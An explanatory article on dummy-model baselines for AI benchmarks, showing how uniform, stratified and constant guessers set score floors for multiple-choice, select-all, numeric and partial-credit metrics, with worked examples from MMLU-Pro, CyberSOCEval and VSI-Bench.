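# Dummy-model baselines: what a benchmark score is worth when guessing already earns points

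## What is a dummy model, and what does it do for a benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models, made up of questions, their accepted answers and a rule for scoring a model's replies. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) also requires that researchers have adopted the test "as a shared framework for the comparison of methods". A dummy model is a program that answers without using the questions, either by picking replies at random or by giving the same reply every time. Its score shows how many points a model could earn without understanding anything.

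A benchmark item is a question and its accepted answer, and the answer key lists the accepted answers to all the items. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's reply matches the key. A model that gets 60 of 100 items right has an accuracy of 0.60, or 60%.

A person can easily tell whether a reply matches the answer key, but a program needs rules for it. If the key has "Ulaanbaatar", the program needs a rule for "Ulan Bator", for "Ulaanbaatar, I think", and for a paragraph of Mongolian history that mentions the city in passing. Many designers avoid the problem with a fixed answer format, a rule that limits replies to a set form such as Yes or No, an option letter or a number. The best-known is multiple choice, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,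 Evaluation and Science, defines as question answering in which the model selects between several potential answers. Some software doesn't require the model to write a reply at all. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge in six languages, the scoring program reads how much probability the model assigns to each of four options and counts the most probable one as its answer, so even a very weak model cannot give an invalid reply.

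Limiting the possible answers to a question makes it easier to guess correctly. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia will almost never guess it without options to choose from, but has a one in four chance when given four cities. On a Yes/No question, the chance is one in two. Over a long test, lucky guesses add up to a fairly steady number of points, so the natural bottom of the scale is above zero.

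The floor is the expected score of a stated dummy model on a stated benchmark and metric. Reuel and colleagues grade benchmarks on 46 criteria, two of which are whether designers include the metric's floors and ceilings and whether they include the random performance level. Practice has lagged behind these criteria. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) names trivially simple prediction algorithms as the best source of floor values, but notes that nobody had curated such data for the vast majority of benchmarks, and measures progress from the first published result instead. Computing baselines takes little work. Lighteval, an evaluation tool introduced in Hugging Face's *Quick Tour*, has a command, "lighteval baseline", that computes them for given tasks.

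### A reference score and a test of the scoring code

People run dummy models for two different reasons, and a dummy that serves one of them well may be useless for the other.

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through ten psychology experiments in a web browser. Their dummy, the Random Agent, has no language model inside and presses a randomly selected valid key on every trial. They use it both to check that the experiments and the scoring run from end to end and to set what they call the chance floor. They ran it ten times on each task. On accuracy relative to human participants, the Random Agent averaged 0.159, while four language models averaged 0.345 over the sessions with enough data to measure. On a score for reproducing typical human patterns of behaviour, it got 0.184 and the models 0.490. On task completion, it got a perfect 1.000, while the best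 of the four models got 0.936. A script that always presses a key will always reach the end, so, as Fernandez and colleagues point out, finishing an experiment is not by itself evidence of ability.

A dummy model used to test a benchmark's code should score close to what arithmetic predicts. A random guesser should get about 25% on a long four-option test, so if it scores 3%, the likely culprit is the parser (the code that extracts the answer from the reply) or the answer key. The IOL-AI leaderboard's organisers wrote a demonstration submission solely to test the code. It contains a copy of the answer key and deliberately returns some answers verbatim, some with a small typo and some blank, so that anyone can see how an exact-match metric and a more lenient text-overlap metric give different scores. Because the program holds the correct answers, its score can't serve as a floor for real models,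 and a comment in the script warns that it "is NOT a model".

Checks of this kind can also reveal that the scoring program itself guesses. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, read the reference scorer of MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found that it credits the model with a random option when the model's prediction is empty. A dummy that returns nothing would therefore earn points, so running one is a quick way to discover the problem.

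### The family of dummy strategies

The standard names for dummy models come from older machine learning. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, as a model does under a fixed answer format. The popular Python library scikit-learn includes *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which offers several ways to choose labels without using the input. Its scoring function accepts an empty value in place of the test inputs and returns the same score.

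The "uniform" strategy picks each label with equal probability. Applied to a benchmark, it is the uniform guesser, and the floor it sets is the chance level. It needs nothing from the answer key except the list of allowed answers, which the format rule supplies.

The "stratified" strategy also picks labels at random, but in the proportions observed in the data. If 65% of the accepted answers are Yes, it answers Yes about 65% of the time. The "most frequent" strategy always gives the most common label. Both need the answer key, or at least a count of each label in it. The "prior" strategy gives the same answers as "most frequent" and differs only in the probabilities it reports. In scikit-learn's example, four data points have the labels 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the most-frequent dummy answers 1 every time and scores 0.75. A uniform guesser would score 0.5 on average.

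A "constant" dummy model always gives the label the user chooses. It can run without the answer key, but finding the highest-scoring constant requires the key. The constant-answer baseline is the score of that best constant, which can be one answer for the whole test or one for each question type.

Scikit-learn's dummies learn their label counts from training data, and the user then scores them on separate test data. A language-model benchmark often has no training set, so whoever computes the constant-answer baseline takes the most common answer from the test's own answer key, which gives the dummy a slight advantage. In one comparison, Xu and Chen used the constant answer that scored highest on the test items. In later comparisons, they chose the constant using a separate set of items, and it was also the most common answer on the test.

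### Two dummies from language-model evaluation

Amazon built a benchmark of roughly 20,000 questions for the KDD Cup 2024, a data-mining contest, to test language models as shopping assistants. The starter kit on AIcrowd, the contest platform, includes a class called DummyModel. It ignores the text of each question and uses only a flag that marks whether the question is multiple choice. It answers multiple-choice questions with a random number from 1 to 4, and for all other questions it shuffles the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and returns it as text. A fixed random seed makes the replies the same on every run.

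This dummy mainly shows entrants what a valid submission looks like. An earlier version on AIcrowd gave its goal as working out the type of task and returning text that the parser for that task can read. Its score is a poor reference. Some of the non-multiple-choice tasks ask for a ranking, where a shuffled list may earn points, but others ask for named entities or free text, where a list of four integers earns almost nothing. A comment in the code notes that generation tasks should ideally get an unconstrained string. The multiple-choice code also doesn't match the documentation inside the class, which gives the valid answers as 0 to 3, while the code draws from 1 to 4. If the documentation is right and the four answers are equally common in the key, every 4 the dummy draws is wrong and it misses every item whose answer is 0, so its expected score is 3/16 of the points, or 18.75%, instead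 of 25%.

In the other case, the dummy serves only as a reference. A public leaderboard for models that handle Kazakh lists "dummy-random-baseline" among the real models. Its accuracies run from about 0.19 on an English exam to about 0.25 on questions about the constitution. Its perplexity is given as 0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and cannot fall below 1, so the 0 is a placeholder, and sorting the table by perplexity would put the dummy first.

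A dummy scores 0.19 on one test and 0.25 on another partly because the number of options differs. *KazBERT Benchmark*, a model comparison produced entirely by an AI agent, reports that questions from Kazakhstan's national school-leaving exam have between four and eight options, and that the random baseline across seven subjects is about 17.9%. The leaderboard also has seven subjects from this exam, but its dummy scored above 18.9% on each, so no weighting of the subjects brings the average down to 17.9%. The questions may differ, or the two dummies may choose among the options differently, but both pages describe the number only as random.

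### One test, two floors

A made-up test of 100 one-point items illustrates the effect of the dummy. Forty items are yes-or-no questions, forty are multiple-choice questions with four options, and twenty require a numerical answer.

| Format | Items | Answer key | Uniform guesser expects | Best constant answer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/No | 40 | 26 Yes, 14 No | 20 | 26 (always Yes) |
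| Four options | 40 | A 8, B 14, C 10, D 8 | 10 | 14 (always B) |
| Number | 20 | 2 occurs three times, other answers less often | about 0 | 3 (always 2) |
| Total | 100 | | about 30 | 43 |

The uniform guesser gets half of the Yes/No items and a quarter of the four-option items right, however the correct answers are distributed. It gets almost none of the numeric items right if the range of permitted numbers is wide. The constant dummy, which gives one fixed answer per item type, benefits from the uneven answer key, in which Yes is more common than No, B is the most common letter, and 2 appears three times. A stratified guesser scores between the two, with an expected 32.4 points from the Yes/No and four-option items together. "Constant" can also mean giving the same answer to every item in the test. The best such answer is Yes, which earns 26 points, less than the uniform guesser gets.

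Humanity's Last Exam is a mixed test of this kind, with 2,500 items. *Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, a blog post by ktibow whose numbers come from the AI model Claude, estimates the score expected from guessing on each type of answer. The 590 multiple-choice items, at a 16.25% chance each, yield about 96 expected points, the 38 Yes/No items yield 19, and over 1,200 items with complex answers yield none. The total for the exam is about 4.65%, and ktibow wrote the post in response to a small model's score of 4.8%. The dummy model in this calculation uses some information about the answers, because the script looks at the accepted answer to decide whether to guess a number, a fraction or a Yes.

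Suppose a model scores 41 on the 100-item test, eleven points above the uniform guesser and two below the constant answers. The comparison with the constant answers' 43 is somewhat unfair, because the dummy's replies of Yes, B and 2 were chosen using the key, which the model never saw. This matters most for the numeric items, where the same answer may appear three times by chance. But a model can arrive at the favoured answer without seeing the key. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3:0.6B, that scored 54.8% overall by nearly always responding Yes. Compared with a uniform guesser's 50%, that score looks like slight logical ability.

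Tuning a model's instructions against a score can push the model the same way. Xu and Chen tested the model Qwen3-14B on questions related to ageing. It scored 0.203, while the strongest constant answer scored 0.539. An automatic search for better prompts then raised the model's score to 0.540 with one prompt set-up and 0.545 with another, a gain of about 34 points. Neither result was detectably above the constant answer's score. On the questions about mortality, the model had answered Yes 16.2% of the time before the search; afterwards it answered Yes in 94.6% and 98.2% of the replies that the parser could read. Without the constant-answer baseline, the 34-point gain would look like a large improvement in the model's answers.

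"The random baseline" is an incomplete description unless the dummy model is specified. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* puts it at 0.25 because each question has four options, so a reader can infer that the dummy guesses uniformly, but not what a dummy that always chose the most common option would score. *DRAssist* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell which party to a dispute has the stronger case, defines both of its dummies. The majority baseline always predicts the side that wins more often in the dataset, and the random baseline picks a side at random. There is also more than one kind of random baseline. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) compares the standard one with a maximum random baseline, the expected best score among several random guessers tried on the same items, which is higher even though every guesser still answers at random.

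## How is the floor computed when the answer is chosen from a list?

A dummy model ignores the question, so its expected score depends only on how often it gives each answer and how often each answer is correct. Suppose the format allows m answers. Let q₁ be the share of items whose accepted answer is the first one, q₂ the share for the second, and so on up to qₘ. Let p₁ to pₘ be the probabilities with which the dummy gives those answers. On the items where the first answer is correct, the dummy is right with probability p₁. These items make up a share q₁ of the test, so they contribute p₁q₁ to its accuracy. The expected accuracy over the whole test is

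p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

### Yes/No and single-choice items

A uniform guesser picks each of m options with probability 1/m, so its expected accuracy is 1/m however the correct answers are distributed. That is 50% on Yes/No items and 25% with four options. A constant dummy always gives the same answer, so its accuracy is that answer's share of the key, and the constant-answer baseline is the largest such share. A stratified guesser gives each answer with probability equal to its share of the key, so its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares.

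In the made-up test of 100 items, the squared shares of Yes and No add up to 0.545, so the stratified guesser scores an average of 21.8 points on the 40 Yes/No items. On the 40 four-option items, the squared shares add up to 0.265, so it scores an average of 10.6 points.

Real answer keys range from nearly even to very lopsided. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that the most common correct letter in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is D, at 26.9%. In task 2-5 of *IPBench* (2025), a test of intellectual property knowledge, B is correct on 165 of 301 items.

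| Items | Share of each answer (%) | Uniform guesser | Stratified guesser | Best constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up test, Yes/No | 65 / 35 | 50% | 54.5% | 65% |
| Made-up test, four options | 20 / 35 / 25 / 20 | 25% | 26.5% | 35% |
| MMLU | 22.9 / 24.7 / 25.5 / 26.9 | 25% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| IPBench, task 2-5 | 18.9 / 54.8 / 20.9 / 5.3 | 25% | 38.3% | 54.8% |

The stratified guesser's expected score is never below the uniform guesser's, because the sum of the squared shares equals 1/m plus the sum of the squared distances of the shares from 1/m. MMLU's answer letters are only slightly uneven, and squaring makes small distances smaller, so the gain there is less than a tenth of a point. No dummy that ignores the question, including the stratified guesser, can have a higher expected score than the best constant, because the general formula is a weighted average of the q's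 and an average can't exceed its largest member.

If the key is balanced, every q is 1/m and the formula gives 1/m whatever the p's are. All dummies then have the same expected accuracy, so it doesn't matter which one a benchmark's designers meant by "random baseline".

A guesser that picks uniformly among m answers scores 1/m on average, even if some answers are correct more often than others, because it has a 1/m chance of picking the correct answer to each question. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* proves this in an appendix.

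Pooling tasks can hide an imbalance in the answer key of a single task. Always answering B scores 29.7% across all of IPBench's four-option items, not far above the 25% expected by chance. A dummy that can pick a different letter for each task scores 31.4%. On task 2-5 alone, always answering B scores 54.8%, as the table shows, so a model that scores 50% on that task does worse than this dummy even though it doubles the score expected from uniform guessing.

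### A floor from the model's own answer frequencies

The p's can also come from the replies of the model under test. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested whether audio language models detect emotion from a speaker's voice or only from the words. They report three baselines for each experiment. The first guesses uniformly, the second always answers with the most frequent emotion, and the third sets each emotion's p to the share of the model's own replies that name it. If a model answers "neutral" 60% of the time, the third baseline also answers "neutral" 60% of the time, but at random.

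This floor is also the average score the model would get if you shuffled its replies among the items and marked them again. That average is the sum of each p times its q. Shuffling leaves the overall mix of replies unchanged, so anything the model scores above the average must come from giving the right reply to the right item. On the 40 Yes/No items of the made-up test, a model that answers Yes 36 times has a p of 0.9 for Yes and 0.1 for No, so its own floor is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62, or 24.8 points. If it scores 25, it is five points above the uniform guesser but only 0.2 points above the average for its own shuffled replies.

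This floor helps distinguish a model that responds to the input from one that merely favors certain answers, which neither the uniform guesser nor the best constant can do. One set of recordings in the study contains sarcasm, where words and tone conflict. Given only the transcripts and asked for the emotion in the words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.8% and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 31.0%. Both scores are well above the uniform guesser's 10.0% and well below the 39.0% for always naming the most frequent emotion, so the two models look similar against those baselines. Their own floors, however, are 10.0% for Gemini and 27.5% for Baichuan. Baichuan would have kept most of its score if its replies had been shuffled among the transcripts, whereas Gemini's replies depended heavily on what each transcript said.

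The method has a blind spot when the key contains only one answer. In another experiment the transcripts were all emotionally neutral, and "neutral" was correct every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, and its own floor was also 96.6%. With such a key, accuracy is simply the share of "neutral" replies, and the formula returns the same number. It can't distinguish a model that recognises neutral text from one that calls everything neutral. (For the other models, Chen and colleagues list gaps of 1.0 to 1.6 points in this experiment. The formula doesn't allow any gap here, so the two figures probably rest on slightly different counts.)

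A floor that depends on the model's own answer frequencies is also awkward to use as a single reference line for a leaderboard. It can fall below chance if the model favours answers that are rare in the key. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, Gemini 2.5 Pro's own floor was 9.3%, against 12.5% for the uniform guesser. The model's own floor isn't the most demanding comparison either. Chen and colleagues call the case where the model's frequencies match the key's the "Bayes-optimal random baseline", but that is the stratified guesser, and the best constant does at least as well.

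### Items with different numbers of options

A uniform guesser has a 1/k chance of answering an item with k options correctly. When k varies, the floor is the mean of 1/k over all the items. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) averages the chance of a correct guess over its questions because real exam papers offer different numbers of answers.

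*PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), built from questions in the style of counselling certification exams, has 8 items with two options, 1,142 with four and 1,102 with five. The uniform guesser averages 4 correct answers in the first group, 285.5 in the second and 220.4 in the third, for a total of 509.9 out of 2,252, or a floor of 22.6%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, 4.48, gives 22.3%. This shortcut always underestimates the floor when the number of options varies, because an item with few options raises the guesser's average score by more than an item with many options lowers it.

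In the formula, k is the number of options on the item, which may differ from the number of labels in the dataset. Each question in the audio study offered between 5 and 10 emotions, so random guessing should average at least 10%. But the uniform baseline for recordings where words and tone agree is 6.7%, or one in fifteen. Most likely, the calculation counted every emotion label in the data, including those a question didn't offer.

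MMLU-Pro, whose scorer fills in a random option when a reply is empty, has the same problem on a larger scale. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark as a harder MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options, and experts then deleted any "wrong" option that turned out to be correct. This left 83% of the 12,032 questions with ten options and 17% with fewer, for an average of 9.47. Descriptions of the benchmark often leave this out. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice testing, and Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page both describe the questions as having ten options.

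The usual 10% floor for MMLU-Pro is correct for a dummy that picks among the letters A to J on every question, even when the options stop at D. A dummy that guesses only among the available options scores higher on average. Computing its exact floor would take the full histogram of option counts, but the published figures give a narrow range. The 83% of questions with ten options contribute 0.83 × 0.10, or 8.3 points. Since the overall average is 9.47 options, the remaining questions must average about 6.9. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a complaint about a leaderboard that had assumed ten options throughout, ekurtic reports that these questions have between 3 and 9. If they all had six or seven options, they would add 2.5 points. If they all had either three or nine, in the mix that gives the same average, they would add 3.2. The floor is therefore between about 10.8%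 and 11.5%. The shortcut of dividing 1 by 9.47 gives 10.6%, which is below this range.

Always choosing the letter that is most often correct scores almost the same as guessing at random. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that this letter is correct on 11.3% of the items in its MMLU-Pro data.

An error of about a point in the floor matters little for a model that scores 90%, but it matters for the weakest models. Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer that Wang and colleagues list, got 15.9%. That is 5.9 points above a floor of 10% but only 4.4 above a floor of 11.5%, so about a quarter of its apparent margin may come from using the wrong option count. Researchers who want a floor of exactly 10% can drop the questions with fewer than ten options, as *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) does. It also removes duplicates, which leaves 9,417 questions.

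### Select-all-that-apply items

Some tests ask for every correct option and award the point only when the selected set matches the key exactly. Nine options then allow 511 possible answers, excluding the empty set, so a guesser that picks each set equally often scores 1/511, or about 0.2%, on average.

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyberSOCEval* that this isn't the only reasonable way to guess. Their benchmark, from Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike, covers two parts of a security analyst's work. The model answers 609 questions about logs recorded while malicious software was running, and 588 questions about reports on attackers and their methods.

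The first baseline for the malware questions is a guesser that picks a number from 1 to 9 at random and then selects that many of the nine options at random. On an item with K correct options, it picks the right number one time in nine. It must then select the correct set from all the sets of that size. There are 9 such sets for K = 1, 36 for K = 2 and 126 for K = 4, so its chance of answering correctly is 1 in 81 on an item with one correct option and 1 in 1,134 on an item with four. Weighted by how often each K occurs in the answer key, the expected score is 0.63%. More than three quarters of that comes from the 38.8% of items with a single correct option.

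A second guesser takes advantage of this by always selecting exactly one option. It always misses items with several correct options, but it has a one-in-nine chance on each of 236 of the 608 items in the calculation, so its expected score is 4.3%. Changing the rule for how many options to select raises the floor almost sevenfold.

Of the two, 4.3% is the better reference for a sceptical reader, because the constant-answer baseline can't be any lower. The 236 single-answer items are spread over nine letters, so some letter must be the sole answer on at least a ninth of them. A dummy that always returned that letter would match or beat the second guesser.

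For the questions about reports, which have six options, Deason and colleagues put the floor between 1.74% and 2.9%. The lower figure again comes from picking the number of options at random, and the higher one from always selecting two, the most common number of correct options (256 items have two and 201 have one). Always selecting one option would do better, with an expected score of 5.7%, about double the paper's upper figure. A random single option is right on average for one in six of the 201 items, while a random pair is right for only one in fifteen of the 256, because six options form fifteen pairs.

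The number of options is also uncertain. The malware calculation assumes nine on every question, but the prompt used to generate the questions specified around six, and the accompanying code accepts at most eight. Experts edited the questions afterwards, and some evidently ended up with nine. If most have fewer, the calculated floors are too low. With six options on every question, always selecting one option would score 6.5% on average.

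The benchmark's main results still hold, because the models scored between about 23% and 34% on malware and between 43% and 53% on the reports, far above any of these dummies. But the choice of floor affects claims about how many times better than guessing a model is. A malware score of 34% is 54 times the lower floor and 8 times the higher one.

### Metrics other than accuracy

Each metric has its own floor. The F1 score, common on Yes/No tests, combines precision, the share of the model's Yes replies that are correct, and recall, the share of true Yes items that the model finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. A dummy that always answers Yes has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of items whose correct answer is Yes.

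On the 40 Yes/No items of the made-up test, that gives an F1 of 2 × 0.65 × 1 / 1.65, or 0.79. The table compares this score with those of the other dummies, calculated from their expected numbers of right and wrong replies. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for Yes and the F1 for No.

| Dummy model | Accuracy | F1 for Yes | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Yes | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Stratified guesser | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
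| Uniform guesser | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The floor differs between columns, so a reader who assumed it was always 0.50 would be impressed by an F1 of 0.75, even though always answering Yes scores higher. Always answering Yes also has the lowest macro F1 of the three, because it never identifies a No. Even when the answer key has equal numbers of Yes and No, always answering Yes has an F1 of 0.67.

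Partial credit raises the floor on select-all-that-apply items. Deason and colleagues report accuracy and the Jaccard score, which is the number of options that appear in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. They calculate floors only for exact matches, but their counts of correct options allow a rough floor for Jaccard too. A dummy that selects all nine options on every malware question scores K/9 on an item with K correct options. The average K is about 2.4, so the dummy's expected Jaccard score is 26%, compared with 0.16% on exact matches. On the questions about reports, selecting everything earns a Jaccard score of 32%. Always selecting one random option is the stronger choice for exact matches, but its Jaccard score is only 11% on the malware questions and 17% on the report questions.

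The floor also depends on how repeated runs are combined. The study of computer science exams asked each question five times and reported the average along with a stricter figure, which counts a question only if at least three of the five answers are right. The floor for the average is the chance that a single guess is right, which is 25% on a four-option question. The floor for the stricter figure is only 10.4% on the same question, if each guess is drawn afresh.

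### Choosing the constant on the test's own key

Choosing the constant answer from the test's own key inflates the dummy's score, and on a short test the bias is large. Suppose a designer writes 20 Yes/No items and picks each correct answer by flipping a fair coin. Someone who committed to Yes in advance would expect to score 50%. But the key will seldom contain exactly ten of each. It may have 12 Yes and 8 No, or 7 and 13, and the best constant answer is whichever appears more often. On average, the more common answer appears 11.76 times, so the baseline's expected score is 58.8%.

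The excess shrinks slowly as the test grows, roughly as 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of items. The best constant is expected to score 54.0% with 100 items and 51.3% with 1,000. The excess is larger relative to the chance score when items have more options. If chance alone had placed the letters in the made-up test's 40 four-option items, the most common one would still have appeared about 13 times, so the 14 B's are weak evidence of a preference for B.

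Tie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) published the code for the "frequent choice" baseline in *MMLU-Reason*, a test of reasoning about images and text. The code finds the most common correct answer in a set of questions and predicts it for every question in that same set. This baseline scored 26.58% on the 977 test items, about three points more than random choice, which scored 23.62%. If every item has four options and the correct letter is random, always choosing the most common correct letter would score 26.6% on average. The baseline's score therefore gives no reason to think that a model could gain by favouring one letter.

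The remedy is to choose the constant on one set of items and score it on another. In the coin example, this returns the expected score to 50%, because chance imbalances in the first set don't carry over to the second. The two sets have to be drawn separately, since splitting a hand-balanced answer key makes the score too low. If the key has ten Yes and ten No answers, leaving out a Yes item makes No the majority among the other nineteen, and vice versa. A dummy that predicts each item from the majority of the other nineteen therefore scores 0%.

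*CLLMate* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting weather events and their consequences, applies the most frequent answers from its training set to every test item. Precipitation, the most common broad type of weather event in training, was correct on 40.12% of test items, and disaster, the most common broad type of consequence, was correct on 40.11%. Flood, the most common specific consequence in training, was correct on only 4.90% because it was rare in the test set. This method avoids the small-sample bias, but it may score below uniform guessing, so a benchmark that uses it should report both scores.

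## How is the floor computed when the answer is a number?

When a question asks for a number, a guesser has no list of options to choose from. Suppose the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and the scoring program accepts only an exact match. A uniform guesser with a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the floor is 0.1%, compared with 25% for a four-option question.

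That protection depends on how many numbers are plausible. A rating from 1 to 5 is a five-option question, with a uniform floor of 20%. Even when the format allows any number, the correct answers may cluster. For example, a test might ask how many objects of some kind are in a room, with the answer being 2 on 45% of the items, 3 on 30% and 4 on 15%. Guessing uniformly from 0 to 999 scores 0.1%, but always answering 2 scores 45%, and picking at random among 2, 3 and 4 scores 30%. The uniform floor depends entirely on the range the designer chose, and nobody can calculate it if the format sets no range.

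### Partial credit for near misses

Scoring rules that give credit for close answers also raise the floor. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Four of its eight tasks are multiple choice. In the other four, the answer is a number: the count of one kind of object, the distance between two objects, the length of an object's longest side, or the size of the room.

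Exact matching would be too harsh for most of these, since someone who puts a 3.1-metre gap at 3 metres has done well. Yang and colleagues therefore use a metric called Mean Relative Accuracy. It divides the error by the true answer and compares the result with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points. The credit for an item is the share of tolerances that the relative error stays below:

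credit = (number of tolerances t for which |guess − truth| / truth < t) / 10

A dummy that answers 2 to every counting question earns full credit when the true count is 2. If the true count is 3, the relative error is 1/3, which is below the tolerances of 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%, so it earns 0.4. If the true count is 4, the error is exactly 50%, which is not below any tolerance, so it earns nothing. On the imaginary counting test above, partial credit for the rooms with three objects adds 12 points, raising the dummy's score from 45% to 57%.

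The effect is much larger when the range is wide. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, a uniform guesser averages about 24% under this rule, compared with 0.1% under exact matching. Always answering 650 scores about 36%.

### The best constant need not be the most common answer

A constant dummy should give the most common answer if scoring requires an exact match, and the value with the highest total score across all the answers if scoring allows partial credit. Yang and colleagues' metric gives a guess some credit whenever the true answer is between two thirds of the guess and twice the guess.

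Suppose the true distance is 1 metre on 30% of the items, 3 metres on 25%, 4 metres on 25% and 5 metres on 20%. Always answering 1 metre, the most common value, scores 30%, because the other distances are too far off to earn credit. Always answering 4 metres scores 47%. It earns 25 points from the exact matches, 10 from the 3-metre items at 0.4 credit each and 12 from the 5-metre items at 0.6 credit each.

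The best constant may not appear in the answer key. If half the answers are 4 metres and half are 5, always answering 4 scores 80% and always answering 5 scores 75%, but always answering 4.1 scores 85%, because it is close enough to 4 to get full credit on the 4-metre items and gets slightly more credit than 4 on the 5-metre items. To find a good constant, a designer can score a fine grid of candidate values against the key and keep the one with the highest score.

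Yang and colleagues' "Chance Level (Frequency)" is the score from always giving the most frequent answer for each task. On counting, that answer is 2, which scores 62.1. It is correct for 53% of the questions, according to *ReVSI* (2026), a later rebuild of the benchmark. VSI-Bench has no counting questions with the answer 1, so by the formula the other nine points must come from questions with the answer 3, which would make up about 23% of the total. (Answering 2.05 would score slightly higher if the parser accepts decimals, because it also earns a tenth of a point when the correct answer is 4.) For distances and sizes, the most frequent value may be an accident of rounding, and some other constant may well score higher than the published baseline.

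### VSI-Bench in 2024

The *Thinking in Space* project page lists the baseline next to the models' scores. These scores date from November 2024 and are now outdated, but they show how high a numeric floor can be.

| | Counting | Absolute distance | Object size | Room size | Average of all eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency baseline | 62.1 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
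| GPT-4o, 16 video frames | 46.2 | 5.3 | 43.8 | 38.2 | 34.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 48.9 | 22.8 | 57.4 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemini-1.5 Pro | 49.6 | 28.8 | 58.6 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Humans | 94.3 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 45.9 | 79.2 |

The humans answered a subset of 400 questions. Gemini-1.5 Pro's row seems to come from the same subset, because Yang and colleagues report that the best model scored 33 points below humans, or about 46, on the full benchmark.

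None of the models tested in 2024 scored as well on object counting as a program that always answered 2. On absolute distance, GPT-4o scored about a sixth as much as a constant answer did. People are poor at judging distances from video, so the constant answer gets about two thirds of the human score without using the video.

The baseline's listed average of 34.0 is probably a mistake, because the eight task baselines average 35.5. Replacing the 47.9 for relative direction, a multiple-choice task, with that task's random-guessing score of 36.1 gives exactly 34.0. GPT-4o ties with the listed average but falls 1.5 points below the recalculated one. Yang and colleagues' finding that seven of the twelve open-source models scored below the baseline holds with either figure.

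The frequency baseline's label has also changed. Yang and colleagues list a separate random baseline for the multiple-choice tasks and call it inapplicable to the numeric ones. A later leaderboard, which includes results from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists the frequency baseline's score of 34.0 as "Random Choice" and identifies it as the frequency baseline only in a note in the data. Readers who miss the note will mistake a constant dummy's score for a random guesser's. Cai and colleagues' standardised scoring corrects multiple-choice scores for chance but still scores numeric answers by uncorrected Mean Relative Accuracy, so a constant guess keeps all its partial credit.

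### A guesser that reads the question but not the video

Guessing one constant per task is crude because it ignores the object named in the question. Refrigerators are all roughly similar in height, so anyone who knows that can estimate the height of one without watching the video. A program that guesses this way is not strictly a dummy, but it still measures how much of the score can be earned without the video.

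Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this on VSI-Bench. They trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers from four-fifths of the test, without any video, and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had scored every part. On the numeric questions, training raised the model's score from 24.0 to 46.0. The four numeric frequency baselines average 39.3, though the comparison is rough because Brown and colleagues average over questions rather than tasks. They also fitted a simpler statistical model to hand-picked features, and on object size it relied almost entirely on the typical size of the named category.

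Qwen2-7B learned from the test's own answers, but a model can also learn the same regularities from other questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions built from the same templates for other scenes. Its score on the whole benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing the video.

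### The 2026 rebuild

*ReVSI* re-annotates the objects and rooms in 381 scenes and replaces all the questions. To make 2 a less successful guess, it restores counting questions whose answer is 1 and adds questions that ask for the total of two kinds of object. It drops objects of nearly fixed size, such as beds and toilets, and distances under one metre. It also removes the multiple-choice task on the order in which objects appear.

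The table lists scores on the original VSI-Bench first, then on the rebuild. The averages cover the seven tasks the two versions share. The models were recent when *ReVSI* appeared in April 2026.

| | Counting | Absolute distance | Object size | Room size | Average of seven tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency baseline | 62.1 → 52.2 | 32.0 → 40.1 | 29.9 → 17.4 | 33.1 → 20.9 | 36.9 → 31.2 |
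| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 → 60.1 | 38.3 → 54.7 | 73.0 → 79.3 | 47.4 → 51.9 | 57.2 → 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 → 56.2 | 33.4 → 41.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 59.0 → 63.0 | 47.4 → 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 → 46.9 | 57.0 → 65.0 | 76.6 → 70.4 | 70.8 → 55.8 | 61.8 → 53.3 |
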